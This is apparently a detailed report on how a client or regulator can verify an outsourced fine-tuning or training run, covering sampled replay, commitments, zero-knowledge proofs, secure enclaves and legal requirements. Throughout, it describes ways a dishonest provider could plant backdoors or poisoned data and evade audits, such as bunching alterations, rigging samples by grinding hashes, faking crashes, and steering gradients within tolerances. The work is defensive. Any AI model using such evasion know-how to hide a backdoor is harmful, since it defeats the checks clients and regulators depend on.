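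A penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. Suppose cheating gains the provider $G$ if it succeeds and costs a penalty $F$ if the client catches it. Cheating doesn't pay on average if

$$F > \frac{1-P}{P} \, G$$

A provider that skips 1% of the work on a $10,000 job saves $100. With ten random checks, the chance of detection is just under 10%, so a penalty of about $950 would be enough to make skipping unprofitable on average. This assumes that the client can collect the penalty, and it would not deter a provider that values a working backdoor far more than the contract.

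### One step or a hundred

The GPU-hours in the table apply only if the auditor has the complete training state from just before each sampled step. Open-1B's published checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so an auditor has to repeat 50 steps on average to check a random step. The 298 checks would then take up to 3,900 GPU-hours instead of 78.

Xia and colleagues encountered a milder version of this when they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with a checkpoint every five. They falsified the records of two steps and skipped the update in a third. The auditor drew ten random targets and rejected the eighth, where the provider had reported a false update size, so it stopped before reaching the skipped update. Checking the eight targets required replaying 34 steps and took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the whole training run.

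The auditor of Open-1B could instead sample whole stretches of 100 steps, at 26 GPU-hours each. Whether this works well depends on where the provider put the alterations:

| Altered steps | Single steps | Stretches, alterations scattered at random | Stretches, alterations bunched together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 810 | 78 GPU-hours | 78 (3 stretches) | 6,600 (252 stretches) |
| 10 | 5,500 | 5,500 (209 stretches) | 20,100 (770 stretches) |

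When the alterations are scattered, a stretch is more likely than a single step to contain one, which makes up for the extra computation needed to check it. A provider that knows the auditor samples stretches will therefore bunch the alterations together. So the auditor should check single steps wherever it can get the states. For Open-1B as published, the auditor has to check stretches of 100 steps, and the last column gives the safer estimate.

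For single-step checks, the provider has to store every state or recompute the ones the auditor asks for. Open-1B's state takes about 16 gigabytes, so storing all 80,957 states would take 1.3 petabytes. Recomputing only the requested states moves most of the extra work from the auditor to the provider.

*SciCheck* solves this more neatly by drawing the sample after each epoch, so the provider can keep the selected states and delete the others. If Open-1B's developers had drawn a sample after every 100 steps, they would have needed about 1.6 terabytes for the states from the current 100 steps and another 5 terabytes for the 298 selected states. The start-up's states are much larger, and 100 of them would take up 84 terabytes. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, would greatly reduce the storage needed.

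### Checking the steps that look unusual

An auditor could try to reduce the number of checks by concentrating on suspicious steps. In Xia and colleagues' system, the provider reports the loss and the size of the weight update at every step. The auditor uses up to about four fifths of its checks on the 15% of steps with the most unusual values and picks the rest at random from the other steps. The table shows how many checks gave at least a 90% chance of selecting an altered step in a 100-step run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

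| What the provider altered | Random checks | Guided checks | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high at five steps | 37 | 12 | 49% shorter |
| Learning rate four times too high at ten steps | 20 | 6 | 67% shorter |
| Update skipped at five steps | 37 | 46 | 38% longer |

None of the skipped updates were among the 15 most unusual steps, so the guided audit checked all 15 without finding one and then needed another 31 random checks among the other 85 steps. Xia and colleagues worked out the number of checks using their knowledge of which steps were altered, which a real auditor wouldn't have. They measured the audit times on a single honest run.

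The third row is probably the better guide for backdoors. A provider can see its own loss and update sizes and adjust a poisoned step until both look ordinary. It can also report false values, which the auditor will notice only if the auditor happens to replay that step. The start-up would do better to choose most of the steps it checks at random, and a few because they look strange.

### Committing before the draw

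All these probabilities assume that the provider chose which steps to alter without knowing which ones the auditor would check, so it has to commit to every step before the auditor picks. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* makes a similar point about chips that save snapshots of the weights for an inspector. The chips have to save them at random times, or the developer could load fake weights just before each snapshot.

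The provider can manipulate the sample if it is computed only from the provider's own commitment. Suppose a hash of the Merkle root determined which 1,000 steps of Open-1B the auditor checks, and the provider had altered 810 steps. A random sample would miss all 810 only about once in 25,000 tries. But the provider could change an irrelevant detail in one record, recompute the 17 hashes between that record and the root, and repeat this until the resulting sample missed every altered step. That would take a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer.

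Su and colleagues prevent this by hashing the commitment together with a random value that appears only afterwards. Xia and colleagues take that value from a public randomness service, using the first number it publishes after the auditor confirms receiving the commitment. The start-up could instead draw the numbers itself once it has the root, but a public source is more useful when others, such as a regulator, also have to believe that the draw was fair.

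Drawing a sample during the run, as *SciCheck* does, gives the provider another way to hide cheating. If it sees one of its altered steps in the sample, it could claim that a machine had crashed, go back to the last checkpoint, and train that stretch again honestly. Crashes are common enough to make this believable, and Open-1B's run restarted six times. The contract should therefore keep each commitment open to checking even if the provider later abandons that part of the run.

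The commitment also has to cover everything that goes into a step. When Xia and colleagues left the data batch out of their records, a provider could train on data outside the agreed dataset and still pass. When they left out the training specification, it could swap the base model unnoticed. The start-up also has to hash the weights it receives and compare the hash with the last committed state, because a provider could pass every check on the run and then deliver a different model.

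## Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware instead of a second run

Every check described so far depends on repeating part of the training or judging whether the results look genuine. The start-up could instead ask the provider for a mathematical proof that it computed every step correctly, or ask it to train on a chip that reports which program it ran. Neither approach needs two runs to match, so differences between GPUs matter much less.

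### What a proof of training contains

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For a training run, the provider commits to the dataset and to the weights after every step. For each step $i$, it then proves that it knows weights and a batch that satisfy

$$W_i = \text{Update}(W_{i-1}, B_i), \qquad C_{i-1} = \text{Com}(W_{i-1}), \qquad C_i = \text{Com}(W_i)$$

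Here $C_i$ is the commitment to the weights and any optimizer state after step $i$, and $B_i$ must be the batch that the training specification selects from the committed dataset. Each proof starts from the commitment where the previous one ended, so the chain links the public base model to the delivered weights. If the provider adds examples to step 40, the equation no longer holds for the agreed batch, and the provider can't produce a valid proof of that step. The client checks every step without allowing any tolerance for numerical differences.

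The client sees only the commitments and the proofs. The start-up gains little from this secrecy, since it owns the data and receives the weights. The secrecy would help a client who fine-tunes a closed model, because the provider could prove the updates without revealing its base weights.

A proof can be much shorter than the computation because of the sumcheck protocol, which lets the client check a very long sum with a few random questions. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the protocol as a basic building block of these systems. Suppose the provider has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 and claims that they add up to 10. The provider treats them as the values of a function at the corners of a square, $f(0,0)=3$, $f(0,1)=1$, $f(1,0)=4$ and $f(1,1)=2$. The formula $f(x,y) = 3 + x - 2y$ gives these four values and is also defined at every other point.

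1. The provider adds up over $y$ and sends the line $g(x) = 4 + 2x$. The client checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 6 = 10$.
2. The client picks a random $x$, say 5, and computes $g(5) = 14$. The provider sends $h(y) = f(5,y) = 8 - 2y$, and the client checks that $h(0) + h(1) = 14$.
3. The client picks a random $y$, say 3, and computes $h(3) = 2$. It then asks the provider to open the commitment at the point $(5,3)$, where $f$ is indeed 2.

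A provider that claimed a total of 11 would have to start by sending a false line, such as $4 + 3x$. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the false line almost certainly has the wrong value at a random $x$. At 5 it gives 19 instead of 14. The provider then has to send another false line to match the 19, and the check against the commitment fails at the end. Real proofs use remainders after division by a prime, often about 256 bits long, so it is practically impossible for a false line to have the right value by luck. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds.

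Matrix multiplication consists of such sums, but functions like the exponential do not. For these, the two sides agree on a table of all permitted input–output pairs, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, a proof system for fine-tuning with LoRA, use the identity

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{X + s_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{X + t_j}$$

where $s_i$ are the pairs the provider used, each encoded as a number, $t_j$ are the entries in the table, and $m_j$ counts how often each entry occurs. The client picks $X$ at random. If one pair is not in the table, the left side has a term that nothing on the right can cancel, and the two sides differ for nearly every $X$.

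### Training in whole numbers

These proofs work with whole numbers, so they cover a fixed-point version of the training and not the GPU's ordinary floating-point run. Fixed-point arithmetic multiplies every number by the same scale and rounds the result to a whole number. With a scale of 1,000, the weight 0.731 becomes 731 and the input 0.25 becomes 250. Their product is 182,750, which the program divides by 1,000 and rounds to 183, representing 0.183. As with Open-1B's integers, the order of the additions doesn't matter as long as the totals stay below the prime. The program rounds by a fixed rule when it rescales, so the result is the same on every chip.

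The provider has to deliver the weights from this fixed-point run. If it delivered weights trained in BF16 and proved a separate fixed-point run, the proof wouldn't cover the delivered weights, because the two runs would end with different weights. To accept the BF16 weights as close enough, the start-up would again need a tolerance.

Fixed-point training may produce a worse model, because updates are often tiny. With 16 bits after the binary point, the smallest possible change is about 0.000015. In simple gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a gradient of 0.01 give an update of 0.000001, which rounds to zero. A weight whose updates are all this small never changes. Keeping more digits solves this but can require larger tables or more of them.

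How much this reduces accuracy in practice is unclear. Xia and colleagues report that 12-bit whole numbers closely preserve the outputs of small, already trained language models, but they leave open whether such formats work for training. Liao and colleagues measured time and memory but not the quality of the fine-tuned models. Open-1B's 8-bit training ended with a higher loss, although a proof system could use numbers with more bits.

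Generating the proof takes far longer than the training. The proof uses 256-bit numbers, and multiplying two of them takes many of the 8- or 16-bit multiplications that a GPU's fastest circuits perform. The provider also has to account for every intermediate value, not just the weights. Liao and colleagues allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total to prove one LoRA step on a seven-billion-parameter model. The computation fitted on one 80-gigabyte GPU only because they processed the layers one at a time.

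Even without a proof, an auditor could repeat a fixed-point training run on any hardware and get exactly the same weights, using roughly as much compute as the original run. A proof takes much more compute, so it is worthwhile only if no auditor may see the data and weights, or if the client trusts no one to repeat the run.

### From small classifiers to language models

According to the 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Garg and colleagues formulated the idea of a zero-knowledge proof of training. Their 2023 protocol handled logistic regression, a simple statistical model without hidden layers.

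A year later, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, proved the training of VGG-11, an image classifier with ten million parameters. Each training step used 16 images and took 15 minutes to prove. An earlier version of the paper, from February 2024, gave 22 minutes, which is why both figures appear in later papers. Proving 3,000 steps at 15 minutes each would take a month, for a model 7,000 times smaller than the start-up's.

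Checking is fast, however. Abbaszadeh and colleagues make each proof also confirm that the previous one was valid, so the last proof covers the entire run. That proof is 1.63 megabytes, and the client can check it in 130 milliseconds regardless of the number of training steps.

By 2025, researchers could prove training steps on much larger models by limiting the proofs to LoRA fine-tuning. Liao and colleagues needed 122 to 249 seconds to prove a step with a single training example on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, plus 156 to 554 seconds to compute the commitments. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds per step on 2,048 tokens, and it combines all the step proofs into one that takes 181 milliseconds to check on a laptop. Xia and colleagues list its model size as not reported, so the method may not be faster. Doubling the rank of the added LoRA weights raised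 the proving time by 86%, which is surprising because most of the arithmetic in a LoRA step involves the unchanged base model and doesn't depend on the rank.

Xia and colleagues, one of whom had worked on zkLoRA, measured it again on an 80-gigabyte A100. The table shows their figures beside the published ones.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11, 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per step of 16 images | 0.13 seconds for the whole run |
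| Liao and colleagues, their own figures | Six language models, 3 to 13 billion | 122–249 seconds per example, plus commitments | 1.9–3.7 seconds per example |
| The same system, measured by Xia and colleagues | 7 billion, 512 tokens | 76 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| The same system, measured by Xia and colleagues | 7 billion, 2,048 tokens | 253 seconds | 39.7 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step of 2,048 tokens | 0.18 seconds for the whole run |

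Xia and colleagues report a slowdown of about 11,100 times relative to an ordinary step for 2,048 tokens. This looks too high, because it implies that the ordinary step took 23 milliseconds, and the arithmetic alone should take an A100 at least 180 milliseconds at its top speed. Perhaps the baseline covered only part of the step. A slowdown of at most about 1,400 times is more plausible and agrees with the "three orders of magnitude" they give elsewhere.

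A full proof would still be impractical for the start-up. If it fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model with LoRA, three epochs over 100,000 examples of about 500 tokens would require 300,000 proofs of 76 seconds each, or about 6,300 GPU-hours. The training itself might take ten. Checking the proofs one by one at 17.7 seconds each would take one machine two months, so the client would also need a system that combines them. Putting four examples into each proof would reduce the total proving time by about a sixth, partly because opening the commitments to the base weights takes about 11.5 seconds per proof regardless of the text's length.

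The provider could also commit to every step and prove only a random sample. For the smaller model, a 95% chance of catching changes to 1% of the run requires a sample of 284 steps. Proving those steps would take about 600 GPU-hours, while replaying them would take an auditor about one.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces and checks it. Xia and colleagues adapted the code of zkLLM, a system that proves a language model's outputs, and found that it didn't tie the proof to the values of the weights, so someone could change the weights and the proof would still pass. The fault was in the code, not the mathematics, but the start-up could not have noticed it from a proof that passed.

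### Proving how well the model does

Some systems that their developers call proofs of training don't prove the training steps. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses the test text, then proves the model's loss on that text. For the operations tested, generating the proof took 41 to 59 seconds on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds on one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second.

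The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps, because the proof doesn't cover any of them. Liang and colleagues state that the proof doesn't tie the model to its training process. A client who can't see the weights could use the proof to confirm that a provider's claimed score belongs to one fixed model, but the start-up has the weights and can run the test itself. Either way, the test can miss a backdoor, as other quality tests can.

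### A chip that reports which program it ran

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a computer that even the operating system can't read or change. In Intel's version, SGX, the processor encrypts the enclave's memory. It can also produce an attestation, a signed report that identifies the program in the enclave. The start-up could use one as follows:

1. The start-up and the provider agree on a training program, and the start-up computes its hash.
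2. The provider loads the program into an enclave. The chip hashes what it loads, and this hash is called the measurement.
3. The start-up sends a fresh random number. The chip puts the number and the measurement into a report and signs it with a secret key that the provider can't read.
4. The start-up checks the signature using the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with its own hash. The random number shows that the provider didn't resend an old report.
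5. The start-up encrypts its data so that only the enclave can read them. After training, the enclave returns the weights with a signature.

The start-up learns which program produced its weights without anyone having to reproduce them. If the GPU adds numbers in an unusual order, the run is still faithful. The program must check the hashes of the dataset and the base model, because otherwise the provider could feed bad data to an approved program. It should also take its seed from the start-up, since attestation doesn't protect against randomness that the provider chose.

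A provider could still run the approved program many times, get a valid report for each run, and deliver the result it likes best. It would have trouble choosing if the enclave encrypted the weights so that only the start-up could decrypt them.

For years, enclaves existed only on CPUs, which are far too slow for most training. In two of the four tests in *VERITRAIN* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023), all on small image models, training on a CPU took more than 40 times as long as training on GPUs and verifying the result. NVIDIA's H100 brought enclave support to data-centre GPUs, so GPU training can now run inside an enclave. The chips have to encrypt the data they send each other, so a run on many GPUs may slow down more than a run on one.

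Some systems use secure hardware only for spot checks. In one cited by Xia and colleagues, the provider fine-tunes normally and commits to intermediate results, and an enclave later recomputes a random sample. Training reportedly took 11–36% longer. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the system stored 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 examples. At that rate, 300,000 examples would take 26 to 45 terabytes. This design also needs a tolerance if the enclave and the GPU round differently.

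### Trusting the manufacturer and the building

An attestation moves the start-up's trust from the provider to the chip's manufacturer. The manufacturer designs the protection and certifies the signing keys, and a mistake in either affects every customer. The keys matter most because anyone who extracts one from a genuine chip can sign a report about a program that never ran.

Zhang and colleagues argue that side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing, can't change what an enclave computes and so can't falsify its results. Their argument holds only if the key stays secret. They mention attacks on SGX that can steal secrets and forge signatures, but set them aside because Intel is patching its processors. The start-up should therefore ask which versions of the chip's internal software the attestation accepts.

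The cloud provider also has physical access to the hardware. Researchers published physical attacks on enclaves in 2025, and Intel and AMD replied that the protection doesn't cover attackers with physical access. That limit is reasonable for a customer who worries about hackers or about a rogue employee with only remote access, but it is much less reassuring for a customer who suspects the provider itself.

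An enclave also doesn't make the approved program safe. If the training library contains a backdoor, the chip will measure and run it faithfully. An enclave doesn't stop the scheduling attack of Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues either, so the specification should still require synchronous training.

### VeriTrain: a statistical check inside an enclave

VeriTrain, which Zhang and colleagues designed before GPU enclaves were common, runs only the checking program inside an enclave. The provider trains on ordinary GPUs outside it and gives the checker the weights after each epoch. The checker tests whether the weights look like the product of real training, and the enclave attests to the result. The provider can therefore keep its intermediate weights from the client, who doesn't have to trust the provider to run the check.

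The checker runs two tests. The first uses an autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress and restore weight updates from honest training. If it restores a new update badly, the update is probably unlike those from honest training. The second test follows each weight's changes over the epochs and checks whether they are stationary, meaning that their average and spread stay the same. It gives each weight a p-value. These values were spread between 0 and 1 in honest runs, but most were close to 0 when someone had invented the later epochs from smooth curves.

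Zhang and colleagues simulated three ways a provider could skip work when training small image models for 100 epochs. One simulated provider copied the weight history of a model trained for another task, and the autoencoder's error was at least ten times as high as normal in the first two of the four groups of epochs. The other two trained honestly for ten epochs and then made up the weights for the remaining 90, one with random noise and the other with fitted curves. The autoencoder detected the random noise. With the fitted curves, the p-values were at least three times as far as normal from those of an honest reference run.

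When the simulated provider knew the autoencoder and tailored its invented updates to it, those updates had lower errors than honest ones. The stationarity test still detected them, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try adjusting the updates to pass both tests.

The thresholds don't transfer well between datasets either. On one set of face images, any limit between 0.10 and 0.40 on the distance between p-values separated honest runs from invented ones perfectly. On location data from Instagram, honest runs averaged about 0.10 and invented ones 0.256, so a typical invented run would have passed under a limit of 0.30, which worked perfectly for the faces.

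Running the slower of the two tests inside SGX took about four minutes. Zhang and colleagues found this moderate compared with the training time for the larger models, but even those had only about 80,000 trainable weights. The autoencoder's first layer connects every weight it examines to 256 units, so the layer would need about 18 trillion connections for the start-up's model. VeriTrain still worked with only 5% of the weights, but the layer would then still need about 900 billion connections.

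VeriTrain doesn't address backdoors, the start-up's main worry. Zhang and colleagues exclude them because they assume the provider wants to save effort, and planting a backdoor takes extra effort. The checker also doesn't establish which data the provider used. In one experiment, a checker that had learned to recognize honest training from Los Angeles data accepted honest training on London data. Zhang and colleagues count this as a strength, since the checker doesn't need the client's own dataset. But a provider could presumably train on another dataset for the same task and pass.

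The start-up's run is also too short for the method as published. Its three epochs would give the checker only two updates per weight, far too few to test whether a sequence is stationary. The provider would have to hand over the weights much more often, at 280 gigabytes each time.

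## What clients and regulators can check today

How much a client can check depends mostly on what the provider hands over. The table compares four levels of access.

| What the client gets | Agreed data | Agreed recipe | Weights that the run produced | Who checks, and at what cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access through an API | Marker examples show that the model learned some of the data | Only the provider's own report | No | The client, with a few queries |
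| The weights | Only by repeating the whole run | Only by repeating the whole run | Only by repeating the whole run | An auditor with the same type of GPU, for the price of a second run |
| The weights, committed checkpoints and logs | Yes, for the repeated steps | Yes, for the repeated steps | Yes, if the auditor repeats every step and the final hashes match | An auditor, for anything from a small sample to a second run |
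| A run designed for replay | Yes, for the repeated steps | Yes, for the repeated steps | Yes, if auditors between them repeat every step | Auditors with many kinds of hardware, after training that costs five to seven times as much |

### A fine-tuned model behind an API

OpenAI's fine-tuning service gives the client only API access. According to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the client can set the seed, the batch size, the number of epochs and a multiplier for the learning rate. OpenAI then returns the settings, the number of tokens it trained on and some result files, but not the weights or a hash of them. The client can compare the token count with its own data, but the count comes from OpenAI, which also ran the training.

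OpenAI writes that fine-tuning jobs with the same seed and settings should produce the same results, but that the results "may differ in rare cases". Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* has the same wording. A client could request the same job twice and compare the results, but a mismatch might be one of the rare cases, and the results could also match because the provider cheated in the same way both times.

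OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start, according to its *Deprecations* page. From 6 January 2027, active customers can't create new jobs.

A client could check much more with the provider's help. Jin and colleagues designed AFTUNE, the system of enclave spot checks described earlier, for clients who never see the weights. The client picks which parts of the run the enclave recomputes. Each part, or block, covers only a few layers and steps so that it fits in the enclave's memory. For a 14-billion-parameter model, checking a block of four layers and eight steps took 77.5 seconds.

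Poisoned examples enter the model through its first layers, so a client worried about them can concentrate on the blocks that cover those layers. Jin and colleagues calculate that if a provider poisons 10% of the data for an eight-billion-parameter model, checking a random 20% of all blocks catches it 35.9% of the time, while checking only 10%, all at the input, catches it 97.8% of the time. However, this model's 32 layers form eight groups of four, so 10% of all blocks is about 80% of the input blocks, and the client has to check most of the data to reach the higher rate.

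The published probabilities imply batches of about 16 examples. If the 14-billion-parameter test used the same batch size, checking every input block of a run over 300,000 examples would take about 50 hours of enclave time, which several enclaves could share. These checks still wouldn't reliably catch a provider that edits the weights directly. If the provider changes 10% of the weights at a single step, a client who checks half of all blocks has a 50% chance of detecting the change.

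### Weights without a record of the run

A client who receives the weights can ask an auditor to repeat the entire run. If the provider trained deterministically and the auditor uses the same GPU type, software and cluster layout, the hashes of the final weights should match. A match confirms that the stated data and recipe produced the delivered weights, even if the provider saved no checkpoints.

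This may cost the start-up less than it expects. Training takes roughly six operations per weight and token, so three epochs over 100,000 examples of 500 tokens need about

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (1.5 \times 10^8) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. With ordinary PyTorch, Donaghy and colleagues got about 40% of an H100's top speed on one machine. At that rate, the start-up's run would take about 44 GPU-hours. A 70-billion-parameter model has to run on many GPUs at once and would probably be slower, but even a few hundred GPU-hours would be affordable for many companies.

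A mismatch would be much less useful, because without checkpoints the start-up couldn't tell whether the provider had planted a backdoor or merely installed a different version of a library.

Signed records help only a little. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a system that signs a record of what went into a training job. The prototype supports simple prediction tasks on tables and images. A verifier can check the signature and compare the hashes in the record with the files. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the record since it was signed, but a provider that controls the system could sign a false record.

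### Committed checkpoints and logs

With committed checkpoints, the two sides can trace a disagreement to a single step. If their hardware differs, they need a tolerance.

In OVIG, Su and colleagues propose a new way to set limits on how much a repeated run may differ from the original. Before the run, the client or someone it appoints repeats a short piece of honest training on several types of GPU and records how much the gradients differ. Like TAO, OVIG sets limits at several percentiles of these differences. A committee of auditors later repeats randomly chosen stretches of the real run and rejects any stretch whose differences exceed the limits. OVIG compares gradients because some training operations shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights.

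Su and colleagues tested OVIG on language, image-classification and image-generation models with ten GPUs. OVIG caught every simulated provider that dropped part of a batch, reused old updates, lowered the precision or tampered with the data. They also simulated a provider that knew the limits and, while staying within them, pushed the gradients in a harmful direction. This attack never succeeded against OVIG, but it succeeded in at least one setting against each of three older methods: Proof-of-Learning, the comparison of rival clouds and the memorisation tests. Proof-of-Learning failed even when the auditor checked one step at a time.

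That is direct evidence that a provider can steer a model while staying within a loose tolerance. It doesn't show that changes as small as rounding errors would be enough, and the failure of one type of attack doesn't prove that OVIG's own limits are safe. Su and colleagues also exclude attacks on the optimizer state.

OVIG added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the work of measuring the limits. Saving evidence only every 2,000 steps cut the provider's storage by a factor of almost 2,000. The start-up's run has only 3,000 steps, so saving evidence that rarely would leave the auditors only two stretches to choose from.

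False alarms could also be a problem. When the dataset, GPU or some other setting differed from the one used to measure the limits, OVIG rejected honest training 0.055% of the time on average and 1.1% in the worst case. If the worst rate applied to each of 30 stretches independently, an honest provider would fail at least one check about 28% of the time.

OVIG also requires the client to publish the training task, including the dataset, and does not keep the data private during disputes. The start-up's curated examples may be its most valuable asset, so it would probably prefer to show them to one auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

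Auditors can check a run designed for replay, such as Open-1B, without allowing for numerical differences, even when they use different hardware. This is useful when the public must be able to check a model. The start-up only needs to convince itself, so it would do better to hire an auditor with the provider's type of GPU.

### A contract for the start-up

The start-up can negotiate before the run and will receive the weights. It should ask for deterministic training and committed checkpoints, with terms such as these:

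1. The specification contains hashes of the base model, the dataset and the training code. It also names the library versions, the number format, the GPU type and the cluster layout, and requires synchronous training.
2. The provider accepts this specification before it learns the seed. The start-up then chooses the seed, and a public generator turns it into the data order and all other random choices.
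3. Every 100 steps, the provider hashes the weights and optimizer state and sends the start-up the hash immediately. All of these commitments stay open to checking, even if the provider later abandons a stretch because of a crash.
4. The provider keeps its logs and the 30 checkpoints, about 25 terabytes, until the audit is over.
5. The contract names an auditor who has the right type of GPU, and a second one in case the provider disputes the result. The provider gives them everything they need to repeat the run, and it fails the audit if it misses a deadline.
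6. The delivered weights must match the last commitment. If the audit fails, the start-up can refuse the model and collect a penalty.

The last two terms follow Srivastava and colleagues, who expect the client to use the auditor's evidence to refuse the model or take legal action. Their scheme also lets the client consult several auditors, which protects an honest provider from a corrupt auditor.

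Hashing after every step would locate errors more precisely, but it could take longer than the training. At the speed Arun and colleagues measured, one ordinary processor needs about 130 seconds to hash the start-up's full training state, so 3,000 hashes would take four and a half days and 30 would take about an hour. Jin and colleagues speed this up by hashing pieces of the data in parallel on the GPUs.

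Before the real run, the provider and the auditor should both train for about 50 steps on harmless data and compare hashes. If the hashes differ, they can look for the cause before anyone has a reason to suspect cheating.

The start-up should then pay for a replay of all 3,000 steps, since a random sample could miss a backdoor. The auditor can replay the 30 stretches in parallel because each starts from a committed checkpoint.

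### What a passed check leaves open

If every step matches, the start-up knows that the provider followed the specification. The specification itself may still have been unsafe.

The start-up's own data could contain poison. If some of its examples came from a website that an attacker had edited, an honest provider would train on them, and the auditor would reproduce the resulting backdoor bit for bit. Publishing the data doesn't remove the danger either, because someone still has to search it. Donaghy and colleagues write that an audit leaves a model's biases in place, although people then know exactly which data to search for the cause.

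The base model could also contain a backdoor. Its hash identifies the file but doesn't show how the developer trained the model. Publishing the hash early protects clients from receiving a version tampered with just for them, but a flaw in the public version would reach every client. The start-up could check the base model's training only if its developer had released the data and a replayable record.

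The training program needs inspection too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a program that appears to train a model but overwrites its weights with prepared values hidden in the training data. An exact replay would copy the same values and pass. An auditor can guard against this by computing the gradients with a separate program. The start-up should write the training program itself or use a well-known public one, and have the auditor read it.

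Finally, the provider could serve a different model after the audit. If the start-up runs the tutor on its own machines, it can hash the weights before loading them. If the provider runs it, the start-up needs to check the answers. AFTUNE can recompute parts of an answer in an enclave, but Jin and colleagues found that BF16 rounding differences were often as large as the changes needed to alter an answer. They recommend at least FP32 for this check, because its rounding differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. Many services run models in 16 bits to save money, so using FP32 would probably make the tutor more expensive to run.

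### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose models on the market to document how they trained them, where the data came from and how much computation they used. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. If the Commission can't tell from the documents whether a company complied, it can evaluate the model and request access to it through an API or other technical means, including source code.

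The Act doesn't require a replay of the training. The Commission can request further information it needs to assess compliance, so it might be able to ask for checkpoints. But the required documents don't include checkpoints or commitments, and a company couldn't supply any it had deleted.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems address poisoning more directly. Where appropriate, these systems must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or pre-trained components. A tutor would generally fall under these rules if it evaluated students' learning outcomes. The start-up would then be responsible for these measures, because the Act uses "provider" for the company that puts the system on the market, not for the cloud company that trained it.

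For high-risk systems, the Act also requires a written agreement with suppliers about the information and technical access the start-up needs to comply. Once these duties apply, the audit terms above would fit naturally in this agreement.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. Such audits could expose a dishonest training run only if auditors receive more than policies and reports, which don't show what happened at a given training step. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a regulator can't use it to force a company to allow a replay of its training run.

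### Proposals for checking large training runs

Regulators face a harder problem than the start-up. They don't write the training specification, they may not know that a run exists, and a developer might spend twice the necessary computation to deceive them. Much of the later work builds on a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*

Under this proposal, AI chips would save snapshots of the weights in their memory at random times and keep a hash of each. For every snapshot an inspector finds, the developer would have to supply a matching training transcript, containing the data, settings and checkpoints that led to those weights. Governments would also track who owns which chips, so that inspectors could choose chips at random.

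Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses some of them for a run of about $10^{25}$ operations in 30 days. It needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total. If a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will have saved at least one by the end. A randomly chosen chip then has about a 3.6% chance of containing evidence. For a 90% chance of finding some, the inspectors must check $s$ chips such that

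$$1 - (1 - 0.036)^s \ge 0.9$$

This gives about 63 chips a month. Shavit estimated that monitoring runs of this size worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumed ten million chips, and the number of inspections grows roughly in proportion to that number.

This system would probably miss the start-up's run. The run uses 44 GPU-hours, so there is only about a one-in-six chance that any chip would save a snapshot during it. Shavit says the framework doesn't apply to small training runs, including the fine-tuning of existing models.

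Even when inspectors find a snapshot, three obstacles limit replay. One is that developers want to keep their weights and data secret. Shavit proposes a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer loads its files into the cluster, which checks them against hashes the developer handed over earlier, repeats parts of the training, and reports whether the files pass. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adopts the same idea and notes that a trusted data centre with the full transcript could check practically every property of a run.

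The size of training runs is another obstacle. Replaying 1% of a run of $10^{26}$ operations would take 1,000 H100s about a month at 40% of their top speed. Checking a 1% sample might expose a developer that used a forbidden dataset throughout the run, but would probably miss a few altered steps.

Nondeterminism makes the trusted cluster harder to build, because it can't easily have the same chips and layout as every developer's own cluster. On different hardware, the regulator needs either a tolerance for differences in results, which a well-funded developer can try to exploit, or training runs designed for replay. Shavit argues that developers would accept a 1% increase in cost much more readily than a 20% increase. Open-1B's method multiplies the cost by five to seven, which is far more than either increase.

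Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the model's own outputs can become training data, which the developer can't commit to before the run. The developer could commit to each batch as the model produces it, but the regulator would then have to check how the model generated the batch as well as how it learned from it.

Some newer proposals address only part of the problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests hashing and time-stamping all traffic into and out of a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. This could expose undeclared training, but other methods would be needed to check whether the declared training followed the rules.

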